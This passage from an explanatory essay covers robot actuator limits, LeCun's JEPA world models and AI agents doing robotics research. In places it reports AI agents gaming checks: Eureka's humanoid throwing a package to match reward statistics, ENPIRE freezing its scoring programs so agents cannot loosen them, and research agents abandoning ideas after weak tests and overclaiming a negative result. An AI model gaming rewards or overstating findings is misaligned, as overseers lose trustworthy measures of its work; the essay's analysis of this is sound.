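Movement may be harder to improve. Electric motors work best when they spin fast and push weakly, as techUK's *Robot Actuators* (2025) explains, but a finger has to move slowly and push hard. The problem gets worse as motors shrink. Halving every dimension of a motor while keeping the same current density in its wires cuts its turning force about 16-fold, because an eighth as much wire and magnet acts at half the distance from the axle. The heat it produces falls only eightfold, so the smaller motor produces about twice as much heat per unit of turning force.

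Gears make up for the weak push. With a gear ratio of *N*, meaning that the motor turns *N* times for each turn of the joint, and ignoring friction:

- joint torque = *N* × motor torque
- joint speed = motor speed / *N*
- motor's inertia as felt at the joint = *N*² × motor's own inertia

Doubling the gear ratio therefore doubles the force and halves the speed, but it makes the motor four times harder to push back.

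Suppose a fingertip 8 cm from its joint has to press with 20 newtons, about the weight of two litres of water. The joint needs a torque of 1.6 newton-metres. If a motor slim enough for the finger provides 0.01 newton-metres, the gear ratio has to be at least 160. With the motor running at 10,000 turns a minute, the joint rotates about once a second, which is fast enough. But the gearing multiplies the motor's inertia at the joint by the square of the gear ratio, or 25,600. If the motor's spinning part has an inertia of 10⁻⁷ kg·m², a plausible figure for a motor that size, the fingertip resists a sudden push as if it weighed about 400 grams more. Without the motor, a 50-gram finger would resist as if its tip weighed less than 20 grams.

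In the pin task, a heavily geared finger keeps pressing on the rim of the hole until a sensor detects the contact and the motor reverses. In some gearboxes, friction is so high that a push from outside can't turn the motor. Gear teeth also need a little slack between them. Half a degree of slack at the joint lets the fingertip move by 0.7 mm, but the pin has only 0.05 mm of clearance.

Designers can put bigger motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables, much as human tendons do, but cables stretch, rub and wear out. Brooks writes that nobody has yet made jointed fingers that are strong, tough and long-lasting enough for industrial use.

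Human tendons store energy at each step and release it at the next, while most humanoids have stiff legs and use powerful motors to correct their balance. If such a robot falls, its legs can swing out with a great deal of energy. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass, so a full-size humanoid may be dangerous to stand beside even if a small one is safe. Brooks advises people to stay 3 metres away from a full-size humanoid while it is walking.

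### Three attempts to build something better

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding new hardware of this kind through its £94 million *Robot Dexterity* programme, which has funded 26 teams. In *Robot Dexterity*, the document that set out the programme's purpose, Read (2024) expects better AI to have only a limited effect on dexterity unless hardware improves too.

Read, the programme's director, also disputes the argument that a robot's body must be good enough if a person can do the job by controlling it. She says the human brain is extraordinarily good at working around bad hardware, so a person's success doesn't show how much easier the job would be with a better body. An animal's springy limbs do part of the control themselves, which is why animals cope with reflexes that take 25 milliseconds or more, while robots typically correct their movements every millisecond.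 Her objection is weaker if the AI is very capable, because it might work around bad hardware as well as a brain does. It would still have to do so quickly and cheaply enough to run on every robot.

One ARIA team, Sangtera, wants to replace the motor and gears with an actuator small enough to fit inside a finger joint. The actuator is made of stacked layers of liquid droplets and electrodes. A voltage changes the droplets' shape, which produces movement. Sangtera claims that it produces hundreds of times more torque for its size than conventional options.

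Another team, Pliantics, makes artificial muscle from a rubbery membrane between two stretchable electrodes. A voltage *V* across a membrane of thickness *d* squeezes it with a pressure of

*p* = ε · (*V*/*d*)²

where ε describes how the material responds to an electric field. For a typical rubber 0.05 mm thick, 5,000 volts gives a pressure of nearly three atmospheres. A membrane half as thick needs only half the voltage, but it is harder to make without flaws, and a flaw can let a spark through. Pliantics has a new shape that it expects to lower the voltage and simplify production.

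A third project is an electronic skin. It combines sensors for temperature and the direction of strain with a material that conducts more electricity when pressed harder.

ARIA doesn't divide the projects into stages in quite this way, but the work sorts roughly as follows.

| Project | Design | Fabrication | Wear testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sangtera's droplet actuator | Arranging droplets and electrodes for the most torque in the least space | Making and stacking the layers at finger size | Running the joint until the layers fail |
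| Pliantics' artificial muscle | Finding a shape that needs less voltage | Producing thin membranes and electrodes without flaws | Stretching the rubber repeatedly at high voltage |
| Electronic skin | Placing the sensors and wires | Joining three kinds of sensor in one flexible sheet | Gripping and rubbing for weeks on a working hand |

AI could speed up design the most, because a computer can calculate the electric fields, forces and wiring. It could also suggest materials and recipes for fabrication, but somebody has to make each sample. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can’t Do Science* (2026) describes how automation has taken over repetitive laboratory procedures while the irregular work of research has stayed manual. Better robot hands could do some of that work, but laboratories would have to make the first ones without their help.

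Wear testing is the hardest stage to speed up. Reflex's target of 20 million bends for a robot's wires would take 23 days at ten bends a second. Bending faster might heat the material and cause failures that wouldn't happen in normal use. Simulations can predict some wear, but they depend on measurements of how the material ages, which don't exist for a new material. A laboratory can test a hundred versions side by side, so AI would save the most time by choosing those versions well and reducing the number of rounds. Inference Magazine similarly concludes that very good AI would reduce the number of rounds but not eliminate them.

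### Managing with the hands robots have

Better hands may not be necessary for most jobs. Cameras can make up for some missing touch, as Physical Intelligence showed when its robot inserted a key using cameras alone. A robot can also estimate the force at each fingertip from the current its motors draw, one of the methods in *When Does Touch Matter?* (2026), though friction in the gears makes the estimate less accurate. When a reader suggested that other sensors could replace touch, Brooks answered that he did not object to any of those solutions, but to training with ordinary cameras alone.

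Zaki Hussein, who runs the touch-sensor company Touchlab, points out in Smith's article that a robot's hand blocks the camera's view as it closes around an object. Better software can only partly overcome this. A camera in the palm or fingertip helps, but it is then doing the job of a touch sensor.

Sunday's laundry robot is a weaker counterexample to Brooks than it first appears, because his essay quotes Benjie Holson's view that folding towels and T-shirts needs only pinching, opening the hand and precision of 1 to 3 cm. The robot's success fits his account, although it also shows how much useful work his objection doesn't cover. A stronger counterexample is the hand Shadow Robot sold to OpenAI, which solved a Rubik's Cube in under four minutes in 2019 after about 13,000 years of simulated practice. With good enough software, the hardware of the time could already do fine finger work, at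 least with one familiar object.

Brooks himself thinks that many useful robots won't have human-like hands. Suction grippers have become much better at picking goods out of jumbled piles over the past eight years, and now do this better than any robot hand with fingers. Their soft cups adapt to the surface, so the control system only has to choose a spot and switch on the vacuum. He expects large markets for grippers that specialise in fruit, clothing or small machine parts. He also expects that within 15 years there will be plenty of robots that people call humanoid even though they roll on wheels.

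His argument is therefore much stronger against robots that do everything a person can than against robots that do a large share of paid physical work. Some jobs are out of reach either way, such as lifting a frail person out of bed. That takes strength, a feel for force and a body that gives under pressure, and Brooks says no current robot has the force sensing and control to do it safely.

### Can AI design the hardware?

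Several of ARIA's teams are trying to automate the design stage. Josie Hughes at the Swiss university EPFL leads a project on the generative design of robot hands, Zenna Tavares at the Basis Research Institute is developing an automated design agent, and Andrew Spielberg's company MorphoAI works on "computer-aided invention" of manipulators. ARIA lists all three projects as active. They show that ARIA expects AI to help with design, but they aren't yet evidence that it does.

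Computer programs have designed simple robot bodies that researchers then built. In 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack used simulated evolution to design small crawling robots, then 3D-printed the parts and fitted the motors by hand. In 2023 David Matthews, Sam Kriegman and colleagues wrote a program that designed a legged robot in seconds on a laptop. They cast the robot in silicone, and it walked when they pumped air in and out of it.

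These robots only had to move across a flat surface for a short time. A hand has to touch objects of every shape, carry dozens of sensors and wires, and survive millions of grips. Simulators predict those things much less accurately than they predict crawling. ARIA allows design teams to work entirely on computers, but expects to pair each of those teams with one that can build the result.

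## The case that robot learning needs a new idea

A better hand would still need a policy to control it. Some researchers doubt that current training methods will ever produce policies with human-like skill, however much data and computing power companies add. Yann LeCun, the best known of them, helped to invent the convolutional neural network, which is widely used to recognise images. He left Meta in November 2025 to found a start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), which has raised $1.03 billion, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

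LeCun often compares machines with learner drivers. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that any teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere a person can, or a robot that can do a job without being trained for it. He concluded that language has turned out to be easy for machines and the physical world hard (凤凰网, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026).

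LeCun explains that language models learn by predicting the next word, which works well for code and mathematics because their sequences are fairly predictable, while most of what happens in the physical world is not. A language model can give a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun calls language models a dead end, by which he means a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. He told Wired that they are getting very good at writing code and will probably become more useful.

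Byrnes objects that a teenager learning to drive also has life experience, but LeCun's supporters base their argument on that experience. Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* says that about 20 hours of practice is enough because the teenager already knows what happens when a car hits a wall. An AI system without that knowledge has to crash thousands of times in simulation to learn it.

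So the comparison is about what the teenager learned before the first lesson. A 16-year-old who has been awake 16 hours a day has had about 93,000 hours of experience. Robotics companies already train on ten times as many hours of video, so a shortage of video can't be the whole problem. The comparison fits two explanations. Current methods may learn too little from each hour, as LeCun thinks, or watching may be a poor substitute for the years the teenager also spent pushing, dropping and catching things.

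### Predicting without drawing every leaf

LeCun's alternative is a kind of world model called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Many world models generate the next frame of a video pixel by pixel, so they use some of their capacity to model details that nobody could predict, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. A JEPA instead predicts a summary of the frame, which can leave out the leaves and keep the path of a moving ball.

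Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built the best-documented example while LeCun was at Meta, and he was one of the researchers. They trained it in two stages. The first used more than a million hours of internet video and no robots:

1. The computer takes a short clip *y* and hides parts of it, which leaves an incomplete clip *x*.
2. A network called the encoder, *E*, turns the visible parts into lists of numbers. These lists are the summary.
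3. A second network, the predictor *P*, uses them to guess the lists that belong to the hidden parts.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder, *E*′, sees the whole clip and supplies the correct lists.
5. Training adjusts *E* and *P* to reduce the difference, |*P*(*E*(*x*)) − *E*′(*y*)|, over the hidden parts.

If training could freely adjust both sides of the comparison, the encoder could give every video the same list of zeros, and the predictions would be perfectly accurate but useless. To prevent this, training never adjusts the copy directly. The copy's settings are instead a running average of the encoder's past settings.

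After this stage the model could fill in missing parts of a scene, but it had no information about what a robot's actions do. In the second stage the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from a teleoperated robot arm. For each frame, the predictor received the summary of the image, seven numbers for the gripper's position, rotation and opening, and the change in those numbers before the next frame, and it learned to predict the next summary. The recordings included failed attempts and didn't need labels, because a failure also shows what an action does.

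To use the model, a person gives the robot a photograph of the result they want. The encoder summarises the photograph as *z*_goal and the current camera image as *z*. The computer then looks for the action *a* that makes this error smallest:

error(*a*) = |*P*(*z*, *s*, *a*) − *z*_goal|

where *s* is the gripper's current state. It tries 800 random actions in the model, keeps the best, tries 800 more that resemble them, and repeats this ten times. The arm carries out the winning action, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again. An imitation-trained policy, by contrast, goes straight from the picture to an action, without comparing alternatives.

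### What the planner could do

Assran and colleagues tried the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. They compared it with Octo, a 2024 vision-language-action model that had learned from more than a million robot recordings, whereas the second stage of V-JEPA 2's training used about 23,000.

| Task (20 trials each) | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the empty gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
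| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

With 20 trials, a score of 65% is consistent with a true success rate of about 41% to 85%. This uncertainty may partly explain why the robot seems better at moving a box than at grasping one. But the lead over Octo is too consistent to be luck, and it suggests that training on ordinary video can replace a lot of robot data.

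The robot also had a lot of help. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied photographs of two intermediate stages, with the object first in the gripper and then near its destination, and the system switched from one photograph to the next after a fixed number of steps. They tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Each action took 16 seconds to plan, so the 18 steps of a pick-and-place attempt needed almost five minutes of computing. When the task was only to reach a position, the gripper got to within 4 cm of it. Inserting a steel pin with 0.05 mm of clearance requires roughly 800 times more precision.

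Looking further ahead is difficult because errors build up with each prediction and the number of possible action sequences multiplies with every step. LeCun has criticised language models for the same accumulation of errors, but his alternative still has this problem. AMI plans to begin with research, and by March 2026 LeCun had given no date for its first world model.

### Prediction and feedback in people

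Assran and colleagues appeal to theories in which people learn an internal model of the world and use it to plan. Scientists who study human movement have a practical reason to believe something similar, because signals from the eyes and skin take time to reach the brain, and muscles take time to respond. If the delay is a tenth of a second, a hand moving at one metre per second travels 10 cm before any correction begins. A person can compensate for the delay by predicting where the hand will be from the command the brain has just sent.

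A standard laboratory experiment supports this. A person reaches for targets while holding a handle that a motor pushes sideways. The first reaches bend off course, but with practice they become straight again. When the experimenter switches the motor off without warning, the next reach bends the opposite way, so the person must have been predicting the push and countering it.

People still rely heavily on feedback. The woman with numbed fingertips in Roland Johansson's videos fumbled matches despite years of experience with them. People seem to combine prediction with quick corrections from touch and from sensors in the muscles.

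V-JEPA 2 also predicts and then corrects itself with a new picture, but it does so every 16 seconds instead of several times a second. Its model of the robot includes the gripper's position but no forces, so Brooks's objection about touch applies to it too. Human movement is good evidence that prediction helps, but much weaker evidence for this way of predicting. Human movement also doesn't show that imitation-trained policies lack an internal model, because a network could form one during training without anybody designing it in.

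### Would a world model be a new paradigm?

LeCun's pessimism about present methods is a forecast, and the past year's results count against its strongest version. Sunday's laundry robot learned largely from recordings of people, yet folded 99% of garments in homes it had never seen. Generalist's latest model managed more than half of its short tasks after one demonstration. Both are far ahead of Octo, so V-JEPA 2's lead over Octo doesn't show that planning with a world model would beat the policies companies use now. But Dyna's slow gains from extra video suggest that present methods could keep improving for years without matching a person.

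It is also unclear how new LeCun's method is. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish evolutions of the present paradigm from paradigm shifts. They describe the present paradigm as training a large network called a transformer to predict human-made data, then refining it in further stages. Evolutions add to that recipe, and large research communities are already working on them. A paradigm shift would be something like a completely new architecture or training procedure, or a move to chips that imitate nerve cells. They count better internal world models as an evolution, but say a switch to explicit ones might be a shift.

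V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers and trained on internet video by the same kind of step-by-step adjustment as a language model. Like language models, it got better with more data and a larger network. The new parts are what it predicts and how the robot chooses an action. *AMI Labs ou l'ambition d'une IA qui comprend le monde*, in Techniques de l'Ingénieur, notes that the tone has changed since AMI's launch, and world models are now presented more as a complement to language models than as a replacement.

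If robots need only an evolution of current methods, research AI has to improve and combine methods that people have already described. It would have much more to do if robots need something as unfamiliar as a new kind of computer, and some of that work would be in factories.

### Could AI find the idea itself?

Even if robots need a new paradigm, more intelligence could still help. People find paradigms by doing research, so an AI that was good enough at research could find one too. Anyone who argues against research AI on the grounds that robots need "a new paradigm, not more intelligence" has to show that such an AI couldn't find the new method, or couldn't find it much sooner than people would.

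Part of that argument comes from LeCun's view that language models will never reach human-level intelligence. If he is right, research AI built from them may never have an idea as good as his. But if he is also right about world models, a person has already had the idea robot learning needs. The remaining work is to make planning faster, extend it over more steps and add touch. Much of that is code, which LeCun agrees language models write well.

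Genewein and colleagues give a reason to expect AI to help research with more than coding. Keeping chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company could run 20 times as many AI researchers within hours or weeks by giving them more chips. Genewein and colleagues also point out that AI algorithms have become more efficient mostly through many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. A large number of competent researchers is well suited to finding such changes.

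Alexander Lerchner, one of the team, is more doubtful and argues that AI trained on human writing may be unable to form truly new concepts. To illustrate this "abstraction barrier", Genewein and colleagues imagine a language model trained only on science from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without first having calculus or the idea of universal gravitation.

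Few human scientists could have done that either, since Einstein had two centuries of physics after Newton to build on. Robot learning may also not need such an unfamiliar idea. JEPA combines hidden-patch training, a slowly changing copy of a network, and planning by trial and error in a model, all of which already existed. Genewein and colleagues agree that current models are excellent at recombining existing concepts. Lerchner's barrier would matter most if the missing idea were about something nobody has put into words, which might be true of touch.

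Computer vision's history suggests a more ordinary obstacle, a shortage of data and computing power. A brilliant researcher in 1990 could have proposed the right network but couldn't have shown that it would beat other methods at recognising photographs, because nobody had a million labelled photographs or a computer able to learn from them. An even better researcher might have noticed in small tests that errors kept falling as networks grew, and persuaded somebody to collect the photographs years earlier. That would have shortened the wait, but people would still have had to take and label the photographs and build the chips.

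Dyna's robot is a small example of this. It learned to turn a lockbox key only with a million hours of video. A researcher who stopped at 100,000 hours would reasonably have concluded that a robot can't learn to turn a key from video. Research AI would therefore need to judge whether a test failed because the idea was bad or because the test was too small.

### Two rejected papers

That judgement failed in the most careful test so far. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training set. An AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six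 days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and separate credit for graphics processors. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but not because of the engineering. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines without help, though nine of 11 colleagues of the researchers had predicted a loop of errors that the agents couldn't fix. The researchers also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

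The agents followed up those ideas poorly. They tested the ideas on small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked, and dropped them when the tests failed. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called that step "a huge leap".

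The researchers provided an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft in about 15 rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the authors later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the failures recurred, although that agent did find a realistic dataset.

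Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Several of the researchers disclose that they already doubted AI would soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. But the conditions were favourable for research AI, because every experiment ran on a computer and money was left over. An agent that drops good ideas after weak tests under those conditions would probably do worse if each test needed a robot.

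### Mathematics that a computer can check

OpenAI's results in mathematics are much more encouraging for research AI. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and that the average result took computing equivalent to three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open question in theoretical computer science.

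Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. About 42% of the main results had such a proof soon after publication, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Human readers have to check the rest. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 more.

Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the result is new or important, and it can't show how the model found the proof. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating that claim as unverified until others can use the model. Still, an AI that has correctly proved even a fraction of these results has found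 arguments that specialists had missed, sometimes for decades. At least one earlier result has been useful to other people. OpenAI's model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that further work has already built on it.

Checking may not be the only reason the rejected papers and the mathematics turned out differently. The mathematics came from a newer model, which might also have done better on Kirgis and colleagues' questions. OpenAI also gave its model precisely stated problems that a correct proof would settle, while the agents in the other study had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question.

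### When only a robot can check the answer

A new way for robots to learn would have to be tested on physical robots, so a low success rate would waste much more time than it does in research that needs no physical tests. Suppose research AI proposed 4,000 changes to robot learning, as many as the problems OpenAI posed, and each one needed 100 hours of robot time. A laboratory with 100 arms would take about five and a half months to try them all. If the AI first picked the 200 it judged most promising, the trials would take a little over eight days. This would help only if the good idea was among the 200, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study tended to discard their boldest ideas first.

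A researcher also learns less from a failed robot experiment than from a failed proof. If Lean rejects a proof, the proof has a gap. If a robot drops the cup, the idea might be bad, the training data might be too small, or the camera might be in the wrong place. V-JEPA 2 worked only after people had tried different camera positions, so an AI that gave up after the first one could have rejected the method.

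Researchers would like a computer score that predicts success on the robot, but a plausible score could easily mislead them, as Assran and colleagues' second comparison shows. The team adapted Cosmos, a video-generating world model from Nvidia trained on 20 million hours of video, and used it to plan for the same kind of arm. It took four minutes to choose each action and failed all 20 pick-and-place attempts. Assran and colleagues point out that researchers often judge such models by how realistic their videos look, but realism is weak evidence that a robot can plan with the model in a reasonable time.

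A breakthrough takes fewer trials to notice than a small improvement, which can take hundreds. V-JEPA 2's lead over Octo at grasping a cup was clear after 20 trials of each. If the new idea works with the data and robots that laboratories already have, research AI could recognise it within days of trying it. But if it first needs a million hours of recordings, as Dyna's lockbox did, someone has to decide to collect them while the success rate in every test is still 0%.

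## What AI agents have achieved when given robotics work

Researchers have been giving language models parts of their robotics work since at least 2023. Eureka, the best-known early system, only wrote reward functions for reinforcement learning.

That job takes a lot of trial and error. Suppose a simulated humanoid has to walk up to a package and push it to a marked spot. An engineer might write

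reward = *w*₁ × (closeness of robot to package) + *w*₂ × (contact with package) + *w*₃ × (closeness of package to spot)

and then has to choose the three weights. If *w*₁ is too large, the robot may collect points by standing next to the package. If *w*₃ is too large, it may kick the package across the room. So the engineer trains a policy, looks at what it does, changes the weights and trains again.

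Eureka automated this loop. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as code.
2. Reinforcement learning in a simulator trains one policy on each reward function.
3. The system keeps the reward functions whose policies did best.
4. The language model receives statistics on each term of those rewards, writes improved versions, and the cycle repeats.

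Judging each candidate reward function takes a complete training run, so Eureka depends on a fast simulator. On standard walking and handling tasks, its reward functions matched or beat those of human experts. By 2023, then, a language model could do one part of a roboticist's job, writing reward functions, at expert level, provided a simulator could score the result.

The scores were also Eureka's weak point, because the language model received only numbers and no images of the robot. The instruction in the package task was to push the package to the spot while staying in contact with it. Eureka's humanoid threw it there instead, which can produce similar statistics.

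Lee and colleagues built the Reward Design Agent to fix this. A model that can process images splits the instruction into subtasks, such as "stand behind the package". It then uses videos of each trained policy to score every subtask from 0 to 1 and describe what went wrong. The agent uses those descriptions to write the next round of rewards. In simulation, the humanoid pushed the package as instructed. On the hardest of 12 tabletop tasks, plugging in a charger, the new agent's rewards produced a policy that succeeded, while Eureka's and the human-designed rewards did not.

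The new agent had a lower success rate than Eureka on some tasks. Its main advantage was in following instructions, which another AI model, GPT-4.1, judged from videos. Both systems trained and evaluated their policies in simulation, which is easier than working with physical robots.

### Seventy experiments on a simulated legged robot

By March 2026 an agent could run most of a training project. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) had Anthropic's Claude train a simulated four-legged robot to walk at a requested speed over rough ground. Using a coding program on a computer with four graphics processors, Claude ran more than 70 experiments in 14 rounds. A person usually chose the broad topic of each round, and Claude decided what to change, edited the code, started the runs, stopped the ones that had hung and interpreted the results.

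The simulator kept freezing on rough ground, and Claude's most useful discovery was that the freezes came with boxes and stair-like shapes. It found this by comparing types of terrain, after fewer simulated robots, different starting positions and larger memory buffers didn't help. Once it switched to bumps and slopes, long runs could finish, although some still froze in later rounds. The switch also made the task easier, because the robot no longer had to practise on steps.

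Claude next read another group's public code and copied four reward terms that its own project lacked, including one for moving diagonally opposite legs together. Its first settings for these terms were so harsh that the robot collapsed at once. With milder settings, the robot learned to follow the requested speed with an average error of 0.263 and stayed up until the time limit in 97% of episodes. Claude reproduced that result five times, but found nothing better in the last two rounds.

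Khandelwal and Gupta also report that the reward rose about 16-fold, from around 7 to 116, but this is weak evidence of improvement because Claude was changing the reward formula as it went. The speed error is a fairer measure. With the other training method in the study, the error stayed above 1.4 because the robot survived mainly by standing still.

The study records one project and has no comparison group, so it can't show whether Claude was faster than a graduate student would have been. It also doesn't report a new learning algorithm. Claude did competent engineering by finding a fault, borrowing good ideas and tuning them. This fits Kirgis and colleagues' test of open-ended research, in which the agents were also much better at engineering than at judging ideas.

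### Agents with their own robots

In June 2026 researchers from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and Berkeley, including Jim Fan and Ken Goldberg, let coding agents experiment on physical robots. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which first automates two jobs people usually do between trials, putting the objects back and judging the result, and then lets the agents do research.

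In the first stage, people record a few minutes of successful and failed attempts and specify how accurate and fast the scoring must be. An agent then writes a program that scores each attempt as a success or failure. For inserting a pin, the program combines the position of the pin's tip in the camera image, the height of the gripper and an estimate of force. For threading a zip tie, it checks from two camera angles that the strap has gone through the head, in under 150 milliseconds.

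The agent also writes a program that resets the scene. After each attempt at inserting a pin, the robot picks the pin up again and holds it over the hole, so it spends most of its practice on the difficult part. Its movements and grip force are limited so that a bad contact stalls the robot harmlessly. People assess these programs, and the agent corrects them.

The programs then stay fixed. Otherwise an agent could raise its score by making the scoring more lenient, without improving the robot at all.

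In the second stage the agents work alone. Each has one robot station, a copy of the training code, internet access and instructions to succeed 50 times in a row. An agent reads research papers, picks a method, edits the code, runs it on the robot and studies the videos and logs. It can use imitation learning, reinforcement learning, hand-written rules or a mixture. The agents share their code, so one can copy a change that worked for another.

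The laboratory had eight identical stations, each with two six-jointed arms, simple two-finger grippers and a single graphics processor. The main tasks were:

- Push-T, in which the robot slides a T-shaped block into a target position without gripping it
- putting pins into the holes of a pin box
- seating a graphics processor in its slot on a motherboard
- picking up scissors and cutting the tail off a zip tie

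The pin task is a version of the steel-pin example, but it is hard to say how close the two are, because Xiao and colleagues give 4 mm as the diameter of the holes in one place and as the clearance in another. A clearance of 4 mm would be 40 times the 0.1 mm difference in the example.

### Two of three agents failed on real robots

Xiao and colleagues compared the coding agents Codex (OpenAI) running GPT-5.5, Claude Code (Anthropic) running Opus 4.7, and Kimi Code (Moonshot AI) running Kimi K2.6. On Push-T, the agents first had to write and improve control programs without training a neural network. All three solved the task in simulation. Codex and Claude Code reached 95% success in about two hours, and Kimi Code took twice as long.

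On real robots, two of the three agents failed at the same task. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to friction and movement that vary between attempts and between robots. Differences between simulators and real robots cause similar problems for policies, but here the variation also misled the agents doing the research. If a change seems to help in one day's trials but not the next day's, an agent has trouble deciding whether to keep it. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* reports that Codex did best in most of the comparisons.

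The agents did better once they could combine hand-written rules with trained networks. The project page for NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* describes one run on pin insertion in which they tried more than 80 ideas in about three hours. A few of them produced most of the progress. The best was an established technique, penalising the policy during reinforcement learning for straying too far from the demonstrations, which added 10.8 percentage points to the average success rate. Mixing demonstrations into the practice data added 3.8 points, and a correction to the robot's controller added 1.3.

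The smaller gains on the list are hard to believe. The agents credited one change with 0.9 points and another with 0.4, but confirming a difference of half a point takes thousands of attempts. If all eight robots had made an attempt every 30 seconds for three hours, they would have made about 2,900 attempts in total, or about 33 per idea. One version of the timeline also includes a rise of 12.5 points labelled "Re-evaluate", which looks like a second measurement rather than a new idea. The agents may have kept some changes that scored well by luck. That does little harm when a few large improvements account for most of the total gain, but it would matter more for a robot that already succeeded 99% of the time.

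Xiao and colleagues also report that pin insertion reached a 100% success rate sooner than with a leading method that involves people. Several of the same researchers had developed that method, and the agents started from its code. The comparison therefore shows that the agents could improve a good existing method, but not that they could have invented one.

### What 99% success means

The headline result is a 99% success rate, and it counts an attempt as successful if the robot manages the task within eight tries. If the tries were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success would be

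1 − (1 − *p*)⁸

This equals 99% when *p* is only about 44%, so a robot that missed the hole more than half the time could still score 99%.

The tries aren't independent, because the robot can react to what went wrong the time before. Its success rate on a first try could therefore be higher or lower than 44%. Xiao and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that recovering from mistakes is part of being reliable. They are right for many jobs. For example, a robot can take three tries to seat a pin, as long as the pin ends up in place and undamaged. The measure suits jobs much less well when a mistake ruins the object, as when a robot cuts the wrong cable and can't try again.

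The target of 50 successes in a row is also modest. A policy that failed one trial in 17, even with eight tries per trial, would have a 5% chance of such a run. The chance of a lucky run is higher when agents keep testing new policies until one succeeds 50 times in a row.

The result is still not trivial, because each task needed contact with real objects and the agents reached these success rates in hours with nobody resetting the scene.

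### Why the robots stood idle

Using more robots shortened the work, but less than proportionally. On Push-T, one agent with one robot took about five hours to reach a full score, while eight agents with eight robots took two hours. Techzine's *AI agents take over robot training at Nvidia* gives a time of about three hours for four. The time for pin insertion fell from more than 90 minutes with one robot to about 40 minutes with eight.

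Using eight times as many robots made Push-T only two and a half times faster and raised the total time on the stations from 5 hours to 16. The cost of running the language models grew even faster, as token use per minute rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents up to four, then jumped at eight.

As the fleet grew, each robot also spent a smaller share of its time moving, while the graphics processors were used more heavily. A robot stands still while its agent reads logs, writes code, fixes bugs or waits for the language model to respond. In a larger team, it also stands still while the agent reads and summarises what all the other agents have tried.

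Such delays added up in a smaller experiment on an easier version of Push-T. According to NVIDIA, Codex got its first success after 55 minutes when it could look at images directly, and after 99 minutes when it had to ask a separate program to describe each image. With neither option, it had to write code to extract what it needed, and it succeeded after 72 minutes. Xiao and colleagues attribute the 99-minute result to the time spent on repeated requests for descriptions.

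In these experiments the robots were often idle while the AI worked, which complicates the argument that physical trials limit the speed of research. A faster language model would have made better use of the same hardware. This was possible because the tasks were short and could reset themselves. If each attempt took two minutes, like folding a shirt, or left spilled water to clean up, the agents would spend more of their time waiting for the robots.

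According to Techzine, Fan says that part of the research can now run by itself and that the researchers mainly review what the agents did overnight. The researchers still had to choose the tasks, build the stations and help construct the scoring and resetting. Xiao and colleagues describe this as one-time work, but it has to be repeated for each new task. For a pin-and-hole task, it took a few minutes of video and some corrections. It would be much harder for "make the bed", where a program would have to mess up the sheets realistically and judge whether the bed was then made neatly enough.

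### The robot dog and the beach ball

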